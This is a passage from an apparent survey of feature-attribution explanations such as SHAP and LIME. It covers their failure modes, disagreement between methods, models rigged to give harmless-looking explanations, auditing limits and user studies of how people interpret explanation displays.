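These inputs can hide a feature completely, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* shows with data arranged in a ring. Four equally common instances are enough to see how: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Let the model be

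$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

For all four instances, the output equals $x_1$, yet the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero and the output is attributed entirely to $x_2$. For the instance $(1,0)$, adding $x_1$ first lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because half of the values filled in for $x_2$ produce impossible inputs with an output of −3. Adding $x_1$ after $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel when averaged.

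No plot, average or clustering of these four explanations could show that the model depends on $x_1$. Shuffling each column before explaining the instances, as the paper recommends, would raise the average absolute value for $x_1$ to 0.5.

### When methods disagree

An analyst who is unsure about one explanation method can try another, but the two often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable between methods.

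Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those that both methods rank in the same position. If one method lists income, savings and debt, in order of importance, and another lists savings, income and postcode, their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

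"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of pixels or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity over slightly altered copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

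In a follow-up study, practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and 1, and an instance has values of 1 and 10. A sensitivity map scores the features 3 and 1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero scores them 3 and 10. The rankings are opposite because a sensitivity map measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the difference from the baseline output. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since all five methods in Clark and colleagues' main experiment highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been a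 useful cue.

To resolve disagreements between methods, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, merge the rankings from LIME, SHAP and anchors for each prediction, giving more weight to methods that score well on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Their main aim is only that the merged ranking should not be the worst on any of these measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. Neither approach removes errors that the methods share, just as averaging over instances does not remove bias.

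### Models built to show harmless explanations

The errors so far are unintentional, but a company might also want to hide how its model works. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered inputs, and the model can behave differently on those than on real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone could use this difference to conceal discrimination.

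"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, built using data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Standard LIME and SHAP explanations made these models look harmless by highlighting irrelevant features. Aggregating explanations does not protect against this manipulation, because an average of thousands of misleading explanations is also misleading.

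The models' decisions about real people followed race or gender exactly, so a simple table of decisions by group would have shown the discrimination. This supports Wachter and colleagues' view that statistics on the outputs are better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can reveal how a model responds to small changes in a feature. A refused applicant might want to know whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the score. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

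- *Completeness* is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average for the baseline data.
- *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline data to include some values of the feature outside the small range the user is asking about. The second requirement is that the set of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second requirement.

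Now suppose that the user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let *specificity* be the probability of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case among models where it rises. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of correctly answering "falls", in the worst case among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

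Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

A model that uses only income illustrates the main idea of the proof. By completeness, income's attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 0.5, the attribution is zero. The score could still be rising, falling or flat near the applicant's income, because the model's scores for much richer or poorer people can always bring the average to 0.5. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

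A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero because its effects cancel, even when every combination of features is realistic. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Suppose a model gives patients a score of 3 if they take neither of two drugs, 0 if they take one and 1 if they take both. Half of the patients take each drug, independently, so the average score is 1. For a patient on both drugs, revealing either drug first lowers the average to 0.5, and revealing the other raises it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each drug's Shapley value is zero, although stopping either drug would lower the patient's score from 1 to 0.

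The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict if the output would rise or fall, or if it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

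These results are strong evidence against using a Shapley value to advise an applicant to earn more. The value may still be right for its intended purpose, which is to divide up the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Collecting more explanations does not avoid the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other instances more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that exact SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep. This holds for any finite number of explanations. The same explanations become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

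Claims about how often something happens are easier to support. If a surrogate matches a lender's model on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen new applicants, it will probably match the model on close to 95% of similar applicants, however complicated the model is. A global summary can therefore be reliable about a population even if nobody can use it to predict how the model would respond to a particular change.

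### Auditing explanations without access to the model

Someone who does not trust a company's explanations might try to check them against its decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this would require. In its framework, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. This covers anchors such as "no savings, so refuse", but not Shapley values, which have no clear region.

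The auditor receives randomly chosen instances with their predictions and explanations, but cannot run the model on other inputs. From these, the auditor tries to estimate what share of the explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a set fraction of the rule's region. To check a rule, the auditor needs other instances in the same region. If a region contains one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain nobody else to check the rule against.

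Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditing procedure that uses fewer than roughly $1/\lambda$ instances gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also give a procedure that needs a number of instances roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so this dependence is close to the best possible.

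The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule either is wrong on at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one instance in 1.2 billion.

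The obstacle is the auditor's limited access to the model. An auditor who could run the model could generate 400 realistic inputs inside one region and estimate the rule's error there to within about 5 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access, and they expect anchors to be easier to audit on tables with few features, where the regions can be large.

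### What can make explanations more reliable

Defenders of local explanations can reply that many of the negative results concern claims that are too broad. The theorems allow almost any model, and Günther and colleagues show that the same explanations become useful when the model's complexity has a known limit. *XAudit* (2022) studied the related task of using explanations to audit a model and found that it took far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for a simple function with one group of correlated features, though scoring them as a group can succeed. An analyst can at least state the baseline, the population and the question that the attribution answers.

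Exact computation is another partial defence. TreeExplainer involves no random sampling, so a feature the model never uses scores zero instead of $0.8s$. But exact computation removes only the noise. The misleading Shapley values in the breakfast, two-drug and four-instance examples were all exact.

The most convincing response is to change the input and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. For a single feature, this means drawing an ICE curve near the instance. Suppose the model's output can change no faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five random trials would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features change together. The same test takes about 20,000 trials for ten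 features, such as ten pixels of a watermark.

These tests can miss errors when the explanations determine what to test. Removing a highlighted watermark can show that the explanation was wrong to highlight it, but nobody will think to test a feature whose attribution is wrongly zero, such as $x_1$ in the example with four instances. The analyst should therefore also change some features that the explanations rank low.

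Testing a suspected cue on a random sample of instances also shows how often the cue changes predictions, which a single edited image cannot. If the analyst pastes the watermark into 400 randomly chosen photographs and 60 predictions change, then the watermark changes about 15% of predictions for similar photographs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. This estimate holds even if every heatmap was wrong.

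## What people learn from these displays

A correct explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) complain that researchers often call a method interpretable without testing it (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*). Researchers who do run tests may ask people to find a flaw in a model, predict its outputs or rate their own understanding. Someone who does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

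### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions for photographs of wolves and huskies. It got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

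| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, especially since both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on it. The students also never saw a good classifier, so their lower trust does not show that they could tell a good one from a bad one.

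Ribeiro and colleagues tested that ability in another experiment, in which online workers compared two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and the other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many misleading words. Removing them lowered accuracy on held-out posts from 94.0% to 88.6% but raised it on web pages from 57.3% to 69.0%, so anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The workers saw explanations of at most six words each, for at most six posts. Each condition had 100 workers. They were good at choosing the better classifier in every condition and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

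Workers could also improve the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, it did much better on web pages.

In these experiments, people succeeded by recognising something that did not belong. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that snow is not part of one, which is much easier than understanding how a model combines its features. The husky classifier also used the same cue in every photograph, so one good explanation almost described the whole model.

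### A planted bias in house prices

*A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2018) tested whether aggregating explanations makes a model's flaw easier to find. Participants compared two models that classified houses as high-priced or low-priced. One had learned from biased data, in which larger houses tended to be cheaper. The biased model was more accurate, at 88.3% against 82.0%.

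There were 100 participants, 25 for each of four displays. Two displays were tables of individual houses. The other two used histograms to show the distribution of each feature, such as living area, among correct and incorrect predictions. One display of each type included explanations.

Krause and colleagues conclude that people found the bias significantly more often with aggregated explanations than with individual ones. They add that individual explanations may even have made people worse at the task. If so, aggregation helped people more than explanation did. But even with the best display, at most about half of the participants found the bias, and at most about 40% preferred the unbiased model.

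The statistical evidence is weak. The two comparisons of bias detection had p-values of 0.036 and 0.031, and the two comparisons of model preference had p-values of 0.048 and 0.098. None of these would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. With 25 people per display, only very large differences can reach significance. For example, if five people found the bias with one display and 12 with another, the p-value would be about 0.04. An experiment would need about 160 people per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%. The researchers presented the study as work in progress.

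Aggregation may also be more useful than it was in this study, because Krause and colleagues chose a task in which people could find the bias with any of the four displays, including the plain table. They expect histograms to have a greater advantage when errors are more complicated or datasets are larger, since a table of 100,000 houses is too long to read.

A quarter of the people who found the bias still preferred the biased model. One wrote that the data was "more trustworthy than my common sense". Krause and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust accuracy too much. However, another participant suggested that this might be an unusual property market, a reasonable thought for someone who had only the data. A viewer who finds a strange pattern can't tell from the pattern alone whether the model or their own expectation is wrong.

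### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand a bicycle or a crossbow until they have to explain how it works. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether local explanations create a similar illusion about a model.

Participants played private lenders on a website that predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest with seven features, each with two to four possible values, so there were only 384 possible inputs.

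The display was a table of 16 loan requests, with a row for each request and a column for each feature. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. Stronger colours meant larger Shapley values, and pointing at a cell showed the exact value. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load another 16 requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

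Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 people online and with 40 people who each had a moderator on a video call. It had up to five stages:

1. The online group spent about five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. The moderated group skipped this stage.
2. Participants explored the display with Shapley values for up to ten minutes.
3. They described in 50 to 100 words how the model made its predictions.
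4. They answered eight questions about what it would predict.
5. They saw how many answers they had got right, along with the correct predictions and their explanations.

After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant knowing only which features the model used and what it predicted. A 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much each value mattered and how features interacted. The average ratings were:

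| After | Online | Moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the Shapley values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Describing the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online group's average rating of their own understanding by 0.42, but seeing the results lowered it by 0.99, leaving it below where it was before they saw any explanation. Between the second stage and the last, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their ratings.

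The best evidence for an illusion comes from the third stage of the moderated study, when 19 of the 40 participants lowered their ratings just from trying to describe the model, before anyone had told them they were wrong. The online study provides weaker evidence because the average rating hardly changed until participants saw their results, and a low score would lower most people's confidence even without an illusion. The online participants also spent an average of only 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated study.

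Six of the eight questions asked which of five bands, such as 0–20%, a borrower's predicted risk fell in. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get about 1.9 right on average, since $6\times\tfrac15+2\times\tfrac13\approx1.87$. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, at most about one more than guessing would give.

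This scoring is strict because it counts an answer in the neighbouring band as wrong. On average, answers were 1.07 bands from the right one in the moderated group and 1.22 in the online group, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Many participants therefore had a rough idea of who was risky.

The participants may not have got their idea of the model from the explanations. All of them saw the explanations before taking the test, and a person who just assumed that a bad credit history raises the risk might also beat chance. The language models in Poché and colleagues' experiment forecast classifiers' outputs well from the task alone. The study is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding, but it does not show how much they learned from the Shapley values.

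### How participants generalised from single cases

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored the table. They began with the colours, looking down the columns for a feature that always had the same effect. One participant sorted the table, repeatedly loaded new borrowers, and soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features. A few samples later, the participant saw a borrower who was an exception.

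Exceptions such as an unusually strong colour guided most of the analysis. When participants noticed one, they often copied the borrower into the simulator and changed one feature at a time, which amounts to drawing a rough response curve by hand. They also compared pairs of similar borrowers to work out why their predictions differed.

All six participants realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. To remember a surprising case, they turned it into a short story. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also mattered. Some assumed that if two dependents had a certain effect, more dependents would have a larger one, and they called the model illogical when this was not the case. Some also found it hard to decide whether an exception reflected a general pattern.

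After trying to aggregate explanations in their heads, participants asked for features that would have helped. Some wanted groups of similar borrowers whose features had consistent effects, and two wanted to sort the table by Shapley value so that similar explanations would appear together.

Chromik's display in *Making SHAP Rap* met part of this request. Next to the table, a box plot for each feature value showed the spread of that value's Shapley contributions over the whole dataset. A wide box meant that the effect depended on other features. The software also flagged very unusual contributions and described the charts in plain sentences.

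In a small test, 16 people explored this display for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six borrowers, with the box plots still in view. They rated their own understanding at 4.07 on average, but six of them did worse than random guessing would on average. Six of the 11 people who rated their understanding at 4 or higher beat that benchmark, as did four of the five who rated it lower. There is no sign in this tiny sample that the more confident participants understood more. The study did not compare the new display with the old one, so it cannot show whether the box plots helped.

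### Local explanations and model-level summaries

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared the two kinds of explanation in a different task, where people received advice from a model and decided whether to accept an application. They reanalysed data from 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who judged job applicants. Some had seen feature attributions, and others had seen what the researchers call model-centric explanations.

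When the model was right, feature attributions raised people's odds of making the correct decision by a factor of 1.46. In the fitted regression, accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the model's reported confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. The reported confidence therefore had a larger effect than the type of explanation.

A correct decision in these cases was also one that agreed with the model, so the attributions may simply have been more persuasive. Cases where the model was wrong can test this. For wrong predictions with low confidence, Cau and Spano found that attributions made people who do not especially enjoy effortful thinking less likely to copy the mistake, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. This result rests on only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041, so it needs repeating before anyone designs software around it.

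The comparison provides little evidence about global understanding. In the loan task, the model-centric explanations were anchors, which are themselves local. The participants also only had to judge the application in front of them, which someone can do well without knowing how the model treats other applicants.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Professionals might do better than these mostly lay participants. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. Five used the SHAP software, which has charts for single predictions, single features and the whole dataset. The other six used a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show exactly what the model computes.

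The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38, for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
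| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

People can notice the first two problems without studying the charts closely. The other four were faults in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

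The replaced ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the age chart. One participant had no idea why that age should matter, but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the software because it was popular. Two participants, by contrast, largely gave up on the charts because they didn't get the kind of explanation they expected.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

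People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, even though the fault was in the display and not the model. Few people in either group voiced suspicion, and the false charts did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated it more ready than not. More experienced participants were less inclined to approve a model after seeing false charts.

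Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. This is a point in favour of models simple enough to draw directly, and the additive model's predictions were no less accurate in this exercise. However, the two groups used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the charts.

The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, which may have made them more passive than they would be at work. The 11 data scientists could explore the data but still missed most of the faults. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed did trace odd values to faulty records, after seeing conflicting rankings. Even experienced users may not look for the cause of a problem unless the display makes the problem obvious.

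### How visual design can reveal or hide bias

How a chart is drawn also affects what people notice. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) recruited 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

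Each participant saw one type of display for seven cases. In one of the cases, a man and a woman were identical in every other feature but got different recommendations. Kaufman and colleagues used the same order of importance and the same contributions in all the displays, so that differences in the results would reflect design and not the underlying calculation. The average scores for six existing designs were:

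| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot, with contributions stacked as arrows | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot, with contributions along one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Response curves for one instance | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

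People who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less, apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias. People shown the response curves had the second-lowest comprehension score, perceived the least bias and trusted the model most.

Comprehension scores for response curves and anchors were low partly because the test questions were about which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way. A bar chart of contributions shows this directly, but a viewer has to infer it from a set of curves. Questions about what would happen if an applicant worked longer hours would have favoured the curves. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not capture everything people can learn from these curves.

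They then changed one thing at a time and measured each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact contributions to the response curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same biased model, with a more complicated display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

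The result in the last row is the most troubling. People understood the model about as well with the more complicated display, but they saw less bias in it and trusted it more. A company could therefore make an unfair model look better without falsifying any numbers, by adding curves that appear when the user points at a feature.

The effects in that row are small, though, and less certain than they look from the reported p-values. Each version had only about 75 participants, so p-values this low for such small effects probably mean that the analysis treated each person's answers to the seven cases as independent, which they are not. This matters much less for the effect of exact contributions on comprehension, which is large.

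People's own interests had a much larger effect than the design. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one.

Perceived bias is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age, a judgement they could have made without looking at any of the contributions. As in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood and how well they scored was only 0.33.

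### Small models, short sessions and missing comparisons

These experiments used much simpler models than most that people need explained. Lay users who struggle with seven features are unlikely to do better with 79. But testing small models may also understate the advantages of aggregation. A determined reader could work through all 384 possible borrowers in the loan study, whereas someone with a hundred thousand patient records has to rely on summaries.

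Most of the lay users worked for under an hour on an invented task, so they had little reason to care about the result. In the hospital study, a doctor who knew the drugs and the hospital's routines helped interpret the explanations over a much longer project. However, that study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the display helped.

None of the experiments directly tested whether aggregated explanations help people to predict a model's behaviour. Krause and colleagues compared individual and aggregated explanations, but they asked people to find a bias rather than predict outputs. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, people did predict outputs, but everyone saw the same display. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see only predictions, individual explanations, aggregated explanations or a small decision tree. Everyone would then predict the model's outputs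 for new cases, including some in which the features interact. The group that saw only predictions would show how well people can predict outputs using common sense, without any explanation.
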